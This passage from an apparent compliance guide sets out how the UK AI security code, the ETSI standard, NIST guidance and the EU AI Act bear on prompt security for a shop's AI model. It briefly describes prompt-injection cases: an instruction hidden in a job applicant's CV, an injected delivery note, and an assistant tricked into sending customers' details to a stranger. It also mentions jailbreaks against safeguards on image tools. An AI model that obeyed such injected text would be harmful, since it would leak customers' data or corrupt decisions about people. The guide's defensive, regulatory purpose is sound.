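The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary. It marks requirements with "shall" and recommendations with "should", but even the requirements apply only to organisations that choose to follow the Code. The government submitted the Code to ETSI, a European standards body, as the basis for an international standard. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) keeps most of the Code's wording. The table gives the provisions that matter most for prompts.

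| What the texts ask for | UK Code | ETSI standard | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| "an audit log of changes to system prompts or other model configuration" | 8.3 | 5.2.4-3 | Should |
| An audit trail that includes the "lifecycle management of models, datasets and prompts" | 2.3 | 5.1.2-3 | Shall |
| Only the permissions on other systems that the AI system needs, with their risks assessed | 2.6 | 5.1.2-6 | Shall |
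| Controls on identified risks "in line with their corporate risk tolerance" | 3.1.3 | 5.1.3-1.3 | Shall |
| Security testing of released systems | 9.1 | 5.2.5-1 | Shall |
| Independent security testers | 9.2.1 | 5.2.5-2.1 | Should |
| The ability to restore "a known good state" | 5.3.1 | 5.2.1-3.1 | Should |

The audit trail is required but the log of prompt changes is only recommended, which is odd because a company can hardly document how it manages a prompt over time without recording the changes. The version record described earlier would serve for both.

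Both texts divide responsibilities between developers, who create or adapt an AI system, and system operators, who deploy one. The shop is probably both, because it built the assistant around someone else's model and runs it. The provisions on audit trails and prompt logs address developers, and the one on risk tolerance addresses operators. Neither text specifies which manager should accept a risk, so the shop has to decide.

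A further provision requires developers and operators to ensure that their systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks". No one could promise this in the literal sense for prompt injection, and the texts also state that "a higher level of risk will remain" after a company has applied its controls. A sensible reading is that the system should limit the damage when an attack succeeds. Operators must tell users about any threat that developers can't resolve. The shop could do this without helping attackers by telling customers that a refund is final only when they receive a confirmation email.

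The ETSI standard also requires operators to log system and user actions, and recommends new security tests after a major update. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* gives examples of how companies can comply but allows other solutions.

ETSI adopted the text as a European Standard on December 8, 2025. National standards bodies had until September 30, 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting standard. That deadline did not make the standard law for businesses. The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EVS, 2025), lists no directive or regulation connected with the standard. A company that follows the standard shouldn't assume that doing so satisfies the EU's AI Act. A contract can still make the standard binding, for example if a large customer requires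 it as a condition of buying the company's software.

### NIST's guidance

NIST's generative AI profile is also voluntary. It is meant for organisations in any sector that design, develop, use or evaluate AI, and they can adapt its suggestions to their resources and risk tolerance. Of its 12 risk categories, information security is the closest to this subject, and it includes a larger attack surface for targeted attacks. The profile describes the science of measuring AI and its safety as generally immature, which is a good reason not to treat a test score as a guarantee.

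NIST has covered prompt injection more directly in a report on attacks on machine learning. MeriTalk, a trade publication, reports that the document describes both direct and indirect injection and suggests defences such as input validation, output monitoring and red teaming.

NIST is preparing more specific guidance by adapting SP 800-53, its large catalogue of security controls, to particular kinds of AI system. One version would cover assistants built on language models. On October 20, 2026, the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed this version as a proposed use case, and the only outline available was for predictive AI. The new name follows a September 2026 executive order that tells US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

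In December 2025, NIST also published a preliminary draft of a broader security guide, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), and took comments until the end of January. The shop can use these documents for ideas but does not have to follow any of them.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is binding law, and it can apply to a British shop if people in the EU use its assistant's output. Most of its duties depend on what the system is for. Under the Act, providers develop a system, or have it developed, and put it into service under their own name, while deployers use one in their work. A shop that builds its own assistant is probably both a provider and a deployer.

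In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards for meeting them were late. The table gives the dates that now apply.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4, support for staff's understanding of AI | All providers and deployers | February 2, 2025, with softer wording since July 27, 2026 |
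| Article 5, new bans on AI-generated intimate material without consent and on child sexual abuse material | Providers of systems meant for this or lacking adequate safeguards, and deployers who use a system for this purpose | December 2, 2026 |
| Article 15, for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants | Providers of these systems | December 2, 2027 |
| Article 15, for regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices | Providers of high-risk AI in these products | August 2, 2028 |

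Article 15 comes closest to addressing prompt injection. Its text, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance. The recruiter's system in David C's example would normally be high-risk, and an applicant who hides an instruction in a CV is trying to alter its output. The article also lists "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which seems to cover prompt injection, although the term itself doesn't appear.

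It is less clear how the article applies to a user who types an injection into a chat box, because the company has authorised that person to use the system but not to change its rules. The article also sets no maximum attack success rate. It requires measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", so a company would have to justify its own threshold. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in these provisions and finds that earlier research had paid them little attention.

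Under the amended Act, providers will be able to meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if their high-risk system already satisfies the corresponding requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of digital products.

High-risk systems already in use when the rules take effect are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design stays the same. It isn't clear whether a rewritten system prompt would count as a significant design change. A recruiter arguing that it doesn't would need dated records of what changed.

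The shop's assistant is almost certainly not high-risk, because answering questions about parcels and refunds isn't one of the sensitive uses. The amendments also clarify that AI used only for user assistance or convenience doesn't count as a safety component of a product, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

The new bans in Article 5 could matter if the shop sold clothes and added a tool that shows customers wearing them. If users could foreseeably get realistic nude images of other people from the tool without much technical work, the provider would need adequate safeguards against this, including against attempts to bypass them. The provider would in effect have a legal duty to resist some jailbreaks. The explanatory part of the regulation lists "safe prompt design" as one possible safeguard, along with measures such as output controls and abuse detection. Courts can use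 that part to interpret the law, but it doesn't itself require any particular measure.

Article 4 already applies to ordinary assistants like the shop's. It requires providers and deployers to take steps to help their staff understand AI, and the shop could start by teaching refund staff to recognise an injected delivery note. Data protection law also applies now, because the assistant handles customers' names and addresses. If an injection makes it send those details to a stranger, the shop may have broken that law, even though Article 15 doesn't cover its assistant.
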